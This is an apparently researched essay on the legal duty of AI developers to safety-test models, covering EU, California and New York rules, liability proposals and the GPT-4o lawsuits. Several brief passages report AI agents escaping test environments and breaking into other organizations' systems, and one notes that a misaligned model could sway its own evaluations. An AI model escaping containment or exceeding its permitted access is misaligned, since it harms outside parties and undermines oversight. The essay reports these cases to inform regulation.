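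The code's concessions for small and medium-sized companies mostly concern paperwork. These companies may give less detail in the report that each developer sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They may also ask the office for help arranging outside evaluations, and it may provide support or resources. None of this excuses them from testing, so under the act a company cannot skip a test because it can't afford it, though someone else may help pay.

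The drafters did not expect many small firms to need help. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they said they wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, which only a handful of models had reached when the act passed, might soon no longer suit that purpose.

### Enforcement and the exemption for research

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a developer comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be $300 million for the larger developer, almost 16 times the cost of both tests, and €15 million for the smaller one, several times what it owns.

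The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It wanted more from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

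Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies to these incidents. One provision exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Another exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the act generally covers a model once a company puts it to use internally, but not tests before that point, and acknowledges that the question is open.

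On that reading, a model in a closed test environment is exempt, but it is unclear what happens if the model escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, told MLex (2026) that the act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

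Uuk has the better argument about purpose, since people whose systems an agent breaks into are no safer when the agent is being tested. The wording supports Uuk less, because an accidental escape is not obviously a real-world test. If the exemption applies, a developer doesn't need to claim that more precautions were infeasible to explain why it took few during testing.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the concern that the act covers too much research. Academics often publish models and code alongside their papers, which could make them subject to the same rules as Google. The paper argues that academics as a group lack the time, budget and expertise to comply. But the act's research exemption does not depend on a developer's resources, so it could protect a rich company's unreleased model but not a poor university's published one.

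### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that this figure includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

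California's frontier model law requires every covered developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. A large developer must also publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators, "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

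The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The $600 million harm in the invented case would qualify if it consisted of 200 deaths but not if it were money stolen from bank accounts.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe any particular test. If the developer promises Test A in its framework and skips it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, a quarter of what the test costs. Skipping a test it never promised does not break this rule, so a developer that doubts it will want to pay for an expensive test has a reason to leave it out of its framework.

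The developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In practice, SB 53 lets a large developer make any of the four feasibility claims, because the developer chooses its own tests. But the developer may have to make the claim publicly, and competitors, researchers and future claimants could then examine it. The act doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause, so a victim would still have to rely on negligence or product liability law.

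New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought the act close to California's law.

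Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York now defines a large developer by revenue, using California's $500 million threshold, instead of by computing. The state also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The old maximum for a first violation, $10 million, was more than twice the price of Test A. The amended act treats feasibility claims much as SB 53 does, although New York's Department of Financial Services could use its broad rulemaking power to demand more.

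Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* notes that New York may accept federal standards for reporting incidents in place of its own.

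### What a revenue threshold settles in advance

A revenue threshold spares regulators from examining each developer's accounts. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, Test A would cost $4 million, or 0.8% of that revenue, and both tests together would cost 3.8%. Such a developer may be losing money, but it can hardly claim that it couldn't afford Test A. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to prove that it lacks money, because the law already excuses it from most duties.

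Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can spend. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors but has not yet sold anything would fall below the threshold, and would have to give the public only basic information about a model that could be as dangerous as any on the market.

The threshold also misses small firms with dangerous models, though few of them could have trained such a model from scratch. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $140 million. A company that spent this much should have been able to set aside $4 million for Test A. At the European threshold, training would cost about $14 million, and Test A would add more than a quarter to that.

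As computing gets cheaper, fixed thresholds will cover more developers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the thresholds will eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. California partly addresses this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

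A more serious gap concerns cheap modifications to existing models. The smaller developer in the invented case almost certainly adapted someone else's model, since it could not have afforded to train one this capable. A few thousand dollars of further training can remove safeguards that cost millions to build and test. Such a firm has little revenue and has probably not "trained" a frontier model under the American laws. European Commission guidelines from 2025 leave a similar gap, because they generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

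The testing and disclosure duties for advanced models in all three laws therefore do not apply to the four people with the medicines chatbot. In Europe, the rules on medical devices and defective products would probably apply to them instead, and lack of money would not be an excuse under either. A small firm whose adapted model helps criminals break into banks may have no duty to test before release except the general one in negligence law.

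### Making testing part of product liability

The Future of Life Institute has drafted model bills that American state legislatures could adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle whether an advanced AI model is a product. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", given what the model can do and how people are likely to use it.

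Under the bill, red-teamers should have enough independence, expertise, time and access to find foreseeable faults, and the developer should test again after a material change. The developer would also have to keep its test results for at least six years, along with records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If it couldn't produce these records, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case.

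A developer could still argue that the cost of testing was disproportionate, because the bill only requires testing to be reasonable. Lack of time would be harder to argue, since the bill lists giving red-teamers enough time as part of good testing. Nothing in the bill makes a developer's wealth relevant. Technical infeasibility would help a developer but would not settle the case. A court would consider the state of the art at the time, but a developer that had followed it could still lose if its testing, safeguards or human controls fell short in other ways.

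The institute argues that only developers have access to the design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe, and that these developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies. The bill would void those contracts. It would also keep the original developer liable after routine fine-tuning or any other modification the developer should have expected. This would close much of the gap for cheap modifications. The firm that made the modification could also be liable.

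One objection is that testing is something a developer does, not a feature of its product. If two developers released identical models and only one had tested its model, a court could find only the untested one defective, although both were equally dangerous. Courts have so far mostly avoided this result by refusing to treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. But the bill would change less than it appears to if the list of tests is mainly evidence of which faults the developer should have found.

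### Liability without proof of a defect

A second proposal would make most disputes about testing unnecessary. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) describes a bill that would make developers pay for any catastrophic harm their models caused. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

The bill counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or does at least $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by versions that others made.

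None of the four feasibility claims would be a defense. A developer that had run every known test could still have to pay. The institute compares advanced AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even when companies are careful, and argues that victims can't prove what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory. The obvious objection is that such liability is expensive to insure, which critics also said of the European Commission's 1976 proposal.

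The thresholds would produce abrupt differences. If the $600 million harm in the invented case consisted of 200 deaths, the families would not need to discuss testing. If it consisted of 90 deaths and a large amount of stolen money, the families would have to prove negligence or a defect, and the developer could again argue that Test B was not worth its price.

### Protection for certified developers

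Ball proposes giving developers legal protection in return for meeting a higher standard. The government would authorize several private bodies to set standards and check whether developers meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by users' misuse of their models.

If a certified developer's model helped a criminal break into a bank, the bank could not sue the developer for skipping Test B. The certifying body would in effect have already decided which tests were worth their cost. It could also decide how to treat a lack of time or a fault that no known method could find. The protection would not cover a chatbot that recommended a fatal dose to a patient who had used it properly, so the medicines team could still be sued.

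Ball argues that government regulators are unlikely to adapt quickly enough to AI, and that competing private bodies could try different methods at different costs. They would certify whole companies, because models change too often to be regulated one by one. The main danger is that developers would choose whichever body demanded the least testing, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom".

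The Future of Life Institute takes nearly the opposite view, that the public can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. Much depends on whether the government would withdraw authorization from a body that certified dangerous developers. If it did so only after a disaster, the victims would already have lost their claims.

A developer that couldn't afford the required tests would not be certified unless the certifying body lowered its standard for small firms. Without certification, it would remain under ordinary tort law, as it is now. The arrangement would therefore benefit large developers most, since they can afford the tests and have the most to lose from a lawsuit.

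## Time pressure and competition as reasons for testing less

The larger developer in the invented case can't plausibly say that it lacked the $4 million for Test A, but it can say that it lacked the time. Rich developers may have more use for this claim than poor ones, because they are the ones competing to release the most capable model.

The argument usually starts with a rival that will launch before the developer can finish a proper evaluation, for example in three weeks when the evaluation takes eight. According to the argument, if the developer waits, customers will switch to the rival, which tests less. The public would then be using a more dangerous model than the developer's untested one, so the delay wouldn't make anyone safer.

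### How many customers would have to leave

Suppose that the harm a model causes is proportional to how much people use it. The developer's model carries $18 million of expected harm without Test A and $12 million with it. Let s be the share of its use that the delay sends to the rival, and R the expected harm if the rival took over all of that use. If the developer tests, the total expected harm is

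(1 − s) × $12 million + s × R

Testing makes the public safer if this total is below $18 million, but the test is worth its $4 million price only if the total is below $14 million.

| Rival's chance of causing the harm | R | Share that must leave before testing makes the public less safe | Share that must leave before Test A isn't worth $4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12 million | no share is enough | no share is enough |
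| 3% | $18 million | no share is enough | one third |
| 4% | $24 million | half | one sixth |
| 6% | $36 million | a quarter | one twelfth |

The argument that testing does harm by sending customers to a rival works only if the rival is clearly more careless than the developer would have been without the testing, and if many customers leave and stay away. In the example, the rival would have the market to itself for five weeks, or about 10% of a year's use. If the customers then came back, Test A would still be worth its price against a rival with a 4% chance of causing the harm, but not against one with a 6% chance.

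The cost of a safety test arguably should include what customers lose by waiting or by using a worse model. The developer may want to include its own lost sales, but a sale that a rival makes instead isn't lost to society.

A developer would also find it hard to prove that a rival tests less, because it rarely knows what the rival tested before a launch. The rival can make the same accusation, and if each could use the other's carelessness as an excuse, neither would have to test. Judge Hand rejected a similar excuse from the tug owner whose competitors had no radios either.

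The argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will provide it. Once a rival has released such a model, a careful developer's extra testing may prevent very little. The argument is weakest for harm to the developer's own users. If someone takes a fatal dose on the medicines chatbot's advice, the harm is no smaller because another company's chatbot might have given the same advice.

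### Emergencies

Courts make allowances for people who have to act quickly. In Cordas v. Peerless Transportation (1941), an armed robber jumped into a New York taxi to escape his victim. The frightened driver braked hard and leapt out. The taxi rolled on and hit a mother and her two children. The court found that the driver was not negligent.

California's standard jury instruction on sudden emergencies limits this defense. The defendant must prove that someone appeared to be in immediate danger of injury, that the defendant did not cause the emergency, and that a reasonably careful person would have acted the same way.

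A rival's launch threatens a developer's sales but does not endanger anyone. Even if a court treated the launch as an emergency, the developer usually caused the time pressure itself by announcing an early release date or starting its tests late. AI developers should also expect rivals to release models. In Caristo v. Sanzone (2001), New York's highest court similarly denied the emergency defense to a driver who slid down an icy hill, because he should have expected ice in that day's weather.

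The defense is stronger when attackers are already exploiting a released model and the developer releases a fix after an hour of testing. People are in danger, and a hasty fix may be safer than none. But if a cheap test would have caught the weakness before release, the developer helped create the emergency.

### The allegations about GPT-4o

The best-known dispute over hurried testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with it. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The statements about OpenAI's testing in the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, are allegations that the family still has to prove.

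The family alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new model on May 14. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but Altman moved the launch to May 13. To meet that date, the company allegedly "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports". When safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming, Altman allegedly overruled them personally.

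The lawyers at Edelson PC rely here on press reports and on current and former employees. They quote one employee as saying that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The team responsible for evaluating catastrophic risks reportedly called the process "squeezed". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI was in a hurry, but they don't establish which tests it left out or what those tests would have found.

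The family's second, more specific allegation is that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, asking one harmful question and recording the answer without following up. The family infers this from the system card for a later model, GPT-5, which OpenAI published in August 2025 and which also gave scores for GPT-4o. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% when OpenAI used conversations with several rounds of questions and answers.

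The two tests may have differed in more than length, so longer conversations may not explain the whole drop. But people use chatbots in longer conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. The family treats this as proof that OpenAI had concealed a known danger, but the statement is equally consistent with OpenAI having discovered the problem after the launch.

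This difference may not matter much for the claim that GPT-4o's design was defective. Product liability law generally treats a maker as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so the family could argue that OpenAI should have known about the problem in May 2024 even if it didn't.

### OpenAI's answers and the rulings so far

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its lawyers wrote that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

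OpenAI also blamed Adam, claiming that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI will find it hard to show that such use was unforeseeable because, by the family's account, it had a rule for conversations about self-harm from 2022 onward.

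Another possible defense is immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from lawsuits over content that other people post. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says that AI companies may rely on it and that claimants try to avoid it by suing over a product's design. It is doubtful whether the section covers text that a company's own model wrote. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", which matters because product liability applies only to products.

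None of these defenses is that OpenAI lacked time or money, and none depends on whether one week of testing was enough. If a court accepted that ChatGPT did not cause the death, it would not need to decide how long OpenAI should have tested.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy combined Raine and eleven other cases into one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported this and the Raine family opposed it. The lawyers who requested the combination alleged, in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), that OpenAI had designed and distributed ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". The judge did not rule on testing. He found the cases complex and paused them, including any challenges to the complaints, until another judge took over. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the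 claimants, had just filed three more cases that it expected to join the proceeding.

OpenAI has raised other defenses in a related federal case. A widow has sued over the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her response that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company either. In the Florida case about the 14-year-old boy, the judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage.

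### Time and money for longer conversations

If the 73.5% score is a fair measure, the problem was easy to find. A model that fails 26.5% of test conversations has a 95% chance of failing at least one of ten varied conversations, which would cost $2,000 even at $200 each. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with conversations of 200 messages, OpenAI would have needed 299 conversations, costing about $120,000 at $2 a message. Investors valued the company at $86 billion at the time, according to the complaint.

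A shortage of time explains little of the failure to test, because a computer can run hundreds of test conversations at once. Writing realistic conversations takes longer, since the writer must imagine how a troubled teenager might talk over many weeks, and programs that could simulate such a user were cruder in 2024. Clinicians would also need to help decide which answers are dangerous. A team with only a week might not have managed all of this, but it could probably have run a simple version of the test.

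The time pressure also ended once the model launched. Adam began using ChatGPT for help with his homework in September 2024, about four months after the launch, and died eleven months after the launch. OpenAI could have started the postponed tests on May 14, the day after the launch, spent four months on them, and still finished before his first conversation. A lack of time before a launch doesn't justify leaving tests undone in the months after it, especially when the developer can change the model at any time.

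Altman has defended early release as a way to learn. Edelson PC quotes him as recommending "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Early release is a reasonable way to find faults that no test writer would have thought of, but it also exposes users to faults that a test could have found. It protects later users only if the developer looks at the feedback and acts on it. The family alleges "on information and belief" that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they believe but can't yet prove.

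It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have lost by waiting. The petition cites a March 2025 report that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT, and it puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 700 million by that August. A company so far ahead seems unlikely to lose most of its customers over a few weeks, though OpenAI was smaller in May 2024. The complaint also claims that OpenAI's valuation rose to $300 billion in less than a year. Even if the launch date accounted for only a small part of that increase, the company had a strong financial reason to hurry.

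### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, with shared lawyers and many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is deception, for allegedly calling harmful products safe. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing out one release after another without enough safety testing. Florida filed a similar suit in June, which also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

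Time pressure is a weaker excuse against a deception claim, because a developer that had only a week to test could have told the public so without needing more time or money. The states may also avoid some of the difficulty of proving that a longer test would have prevented a particular death, because they object to what the company told its customers.

Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a rushed developer can do harm by testing carelessly as well as by testing too little.

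In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under California's law on unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape at OpenAI, which it claims the company discovered only days later, and with reports that several of the companies were investigating thousands of similar incidents. The groups want a court order, not compensation. An order requiring better testing could bind all five rivals at once, so none could argue that complying would lose it customers to the other four.

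### What developers have written about their rivals

The largest developers have published frameworks that describe when they will add safeguards to a dangerous model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

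Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends some safeguards to the whole industry because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without them. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

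These clauses are mainly about safeguards and offer little support for cutting tests. A developer needs evaluations to decide whether OpenAI's conditions hold, because one that has barely tested its model can't judge whether weaker safeguards would raise the overall risk. OpenAI's clause also applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system. If the Raine family is right about GPT-4o, OpenAI was reacting to a release that a competitor had only scheduled.

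A competitor clause may still matter in court. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and a developer that weakens a safeguard under its framework's competitor clause can argue that it has followed the framework.

Developers and evaluators have also described testing under time pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That same month, the outside evaluator METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff under time pressure had used the model to help fix the software for its own evaluations, which could let a misaligned model influence its test results.

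OpenAI's reply has some merit. A week of automated testing today can include more runs than months of manual work did in 2023, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much a developer tested. A court would learn more from how many independent runs the developer made, how closely they resembled real use, and which kinds of tests it dropped to meet the deadline. A short schedule still limits testing that people have to do, such as when outside experts need weeks to understand an unfamiliar model.

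### Rules that bind the rivals too

If competition prevents a developer from testing, the obvious remedy is to make its competitors test as well. Suppose a law required every developer to reduce the chance of harm to 2%, as Test A does. The rival's expected harm would then be $12 million, and testing would neither endanger the public nor waste money, however many customers left during the eight weeks. The European code gives evaluators 20 business days, which has a similar effect because the companies that follow it all accept roughly the same delay.

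Competing developers can't easily agree among themselves to delay releases for testing, because an agreement about release dates might break competition law. A developer that blames competition for its limited testing therefore has a reason to support rules that apply to all developers. If it lobbies against such rules, its explanation is harder to believe.

The usual objection is that no law can control some developers, because they may work in a country with weaker rules or publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The EU's AI Act partly deals with this by covering companies that sell models in Europe, wherever they are based, but it can't recall files that people have already copied.

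The risk that testing delays will push users to unregulated models depends on who the users are. A hospital or bank is unlikely to switch because the regulated model arrives eight weeks later, but a criminal may well. Common rules are therefore less effective against misuse than against accidents.

Even for misuse, the objection depends on how far behind the unregulated developers are. If they need six months to match a new model, an eight-week evaluation doesn't let them overtake it, and it delays criminals' first access to the new abilities. If they are three weeks behind, the developer has a better argument, but it should have to show evidence of that gap dating from before the release.

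## Should inability to pay excuse a developer?

Courts ignore a defendant's wealth when they decide whether it was negligent, but perhaps they shouldn't. The case for excusing a poor developer rests on a short argument:

1. Nobody is at fault for failing to do what they could not do.
2. This developer could not pay for the test.
3. So this developer is not at fault for skipping the test.

Philosophers often shorten the opening premise to "ought implies can", and few would reject it. But it needs an exception for people who cause their own inability. A man who gambles away his rent money can't pay his landlord, but he is still to blame. The same goes for a developer that raises $10 million, spends it all on computing power and marketing, and has nothing left for testing.

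Even if the developer never had the money for a safety test, that excuses only skipping the test, not the separate decision to release the model anyway. In the same way, someone who can't afford new brakes doesn't have to buy them, but mustn't drive the car without them.

### What a developer without money can still do

Withholding a model takes no cash, but the developer gives up the income it was counting on, and a start-up may have to close. Still, a developer that released its model to avoid closing made a choice, perhaps an understandable one, and can't say that it had no alternative.

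Releasing the model to fewer people is a milder option. In the invented case, Test A would lower the expected harm from $18 million to $12 million. If harm rises in proportion to use, admitting a third fewer users would achieve the same reduction. The smaller developer could spend its income from those users on testing before it admitted more. Limiting access works less well against misuse, because one criminal among the remaining users may be enough to cause the harm.

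The developer could also look for a partner to pay for Test A in return for a share of the profits. Investors would spend $4 million to launch a product that they expected to earn much more. If they all refuse, that is some evidence that the product is not worth much to its buyers, which makes it hard to argue that releasing it is worth $18 million of expected harm to other people. This evidence is weak when the developer gives the product away, because investors then earn nothing from it, however useful it is.

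A developer is in a more difficult position when a fault emerges only after release. Suppose a small company published a model's weights in January, and in June researchers discover that the model helps attackers destroy hospitals' backup files. The company can't afford the $2 million repair, and it can't recall the copies already downloaded. It can still warn people cheaply, but it seems wrong to blame it for failing to do more. One can still ask whether it should have published the weights, knowing that it could neither recall them nor pay for repairs. If it had hosted the model on its own computers, it could have switched the model off and saved money.

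Universities and volunteer projects also choose to release their models, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Keren-Paz (2003), in *Egalitarianism as Justification*, discusses a police officer who fires at a gunman and hits a bystander. The officer acted rightly, but the public benefits from policing, so it is fairer for the public to bear the loss than for the bystander to bear it alone. By the same reasoning, the public should perhaps pay to test a free model that helps thousands of researchers. It doesn't follow that a university may release the model untested. The university may also have more money than the laboratory that built the model. A volunteer project may have no income, but it can share its model with only a few researchers until somebody has tested it.

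### George, Elaine and the price of coal

Keren-Paz also argues, more ambitiously, that a poor person who skips a worthwhile precaution may have done nothing wrong. In one example, George earns $1,000 a month and heats his house with cheap coal. The smoke costs his neighbor Elaine, who earns $18,000 a month, $900. Cleaner coal would cost George another $600. Under the Hand formula he is negligent, because the cleaner coal would cost less than the harm it would prevent. But George has a sick and hungry daughter to feed, and he would have to give up 60% of his income to save Elaine 5% of hers.

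In a second version, Elaine burns cheap coal, which costs George $600 a month. Cleaner coal would cost her another $900, so the formula allows her to keep burning the cheap coal. Keren-Paz thinks the formula gives the wrong answer in both versions.

The reasoning is that a dollar matters more to someone who has less money. If everyone should accept an equal burden for the sake of other people's safety, courts should measure that burden by how much the money matters to the person spending it. George was then entitled to refuse the precaution, so he doesn't need mercy. If this is right, lack of money can sometimes justify skipping a precaution, not merely excuse it.

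This argument makes the standard stricter for the larger developer in the invented case. Test B costs 2.5 times the harm it prevents, a worse ratio than Elaine's 1.5, but it would take only 0.15% of the developer's yearly revenue, while the coal would take 5% of Elaine's income. A court that followed Keren-Paz might therefore require Test B, even though the Hand formula does not.

It is less clear that the argument helps the smaller developer. Keren-Paz would assess the burden on a corporation by looking at who ultimately bears the cost. Here that might be a venture fund and four well-paid engineers, who could easily be richer than the people at risk. The developer can also choose not to release a model, whereas George has to heat his house.

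Elaine loses only money that she can spare, but an AI model can injure or kill. Keren-Paz is much stricter about such risks. Someone who drives at 200 miles an hour is negligent even if he is hurrying to a job interview that might lift him out of poverty. Keren-Paz considers wealth almost always relevant but seldom decisive.

Juries may already think a little like this. Keren-Paz cites studies in which juries found apparently wealthy defendants negligent more often than poor ones. Valerie Hans, one of the researchers, linked jurors' judgments to a defendant's size, status and special knowledge rather than directly to its wealth.

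The best argument for excusing a volunteer project is Keren-Paz's point that society can't call poor people negligent for not taking worthwhile precautions if it has no fair way to reimburse them. But this is also an argument for creating a way to reimburse them. A public fund that paid $4 million for Test A would prevent $6 million of expected harm, even if the developer never repaid it.

### What the public loses, and who pays for leniency

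Suppose the smaller developer's model would bring its users $30 million in benefits. Releasing it untested would cause an expected $18 million in harm, leaving society with a net gain of $12 million. If the developer had to test the model or withhold it, and nobody paid for Test A, society would lose that gain.

This is a serious cost, but the developer's lack of money is only part of the argument. The release is defensible because its benefits exceed its harm, and a court could consider this for a rich developer too. The rich developer would still have to run Test A, because the test would raise the overall gain to $14 million.

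Ramakrishnan expects negligence law to allow for benefits of this kind. For example, once many models can help criminals break into computers, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers. He accepts that the threat of lawsuits could still discourage useful releases, because courts make mistakes and trials are expensive. Small developers have more to fear, since legal bills might bankrupt one that had done nothing wrong.

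If small developers withdraw, the largest companies will also face less competition. Prices may rise, and more people may depend on the same few models, so a single undetected fault could affect all of them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) discusses a similar worry from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, that differing state liability rules would disadvantage smaller developers. Weil replies that fears about innovation are overstated, because a technology as promising as AI will attract investment even if developers have to pay for the harm it does. That is plausible for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show that small firms would survive.

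Exempting small developers from testing would be a poor way to keep them in business. They can afford the $13,000 package of automated tests, and governments or industry groups could subsidize the more expensive ones. An exemption would also give large companies a reason to release their riskiest products through small partners.

Leniency also shifts harm onto other people. When the smaller developer skips Test A, the people its model endangers bear another $6 million of expected harm, in effect subsidizing the developer without being asked. Keren-Paz replies that people accept many subsidies. Passengers on central bus lines help pay for those on outlying ones, and parents support their children. But a bus company spreads the cost over thousands of passengers who chose to travel, while the harm from an accident falls entirely on whoever happens to be hurt.

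Leniency could be fair in a narrow range of cases where users agree to the risk. If adults chose a free tool after its makers had told them plainly that nobody had tested it properly, and it could harm only them, they would have little to complain about. Weil points out that dissatisfied users can also switch to a competitor, whereas outsiders have no such leverage.

Courts in Finland and Sweden can reduce the compensation a defendant owes after considering both sides' means, without denying that the defendant was at fault. For a company, bankruptcy already has much the same effect, because the company can't lose more than it owns.

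### The judgment-proof problem

A developer that can't lose more than it owns has too little reason to prevent harms larger than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) summarizes the first formal analysis of it, which Steven Shavell published in 1986.

Shavell compared two rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, and it takes too little care whenever its assets are smaller than the harm. Under negligence, a firm that takes enough care pays nothing, so it stays careful until its assets fall below a threshold that is lower than the harm.

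In the invented case, a developer needs far more assets under strict liability than under negligence before testing makes financial sense. Assume a developer that skips a required test must pay for all the harm that follows, up to the limit of its assets. Under negligence, a developer with $134 million would run Test A, because skipping it would carry a 3% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of just over $4 million. Under strict liability, the test would lower the developer's chance of ruin by only one percentage point, so it would need about $392 million before the test was worth the price.

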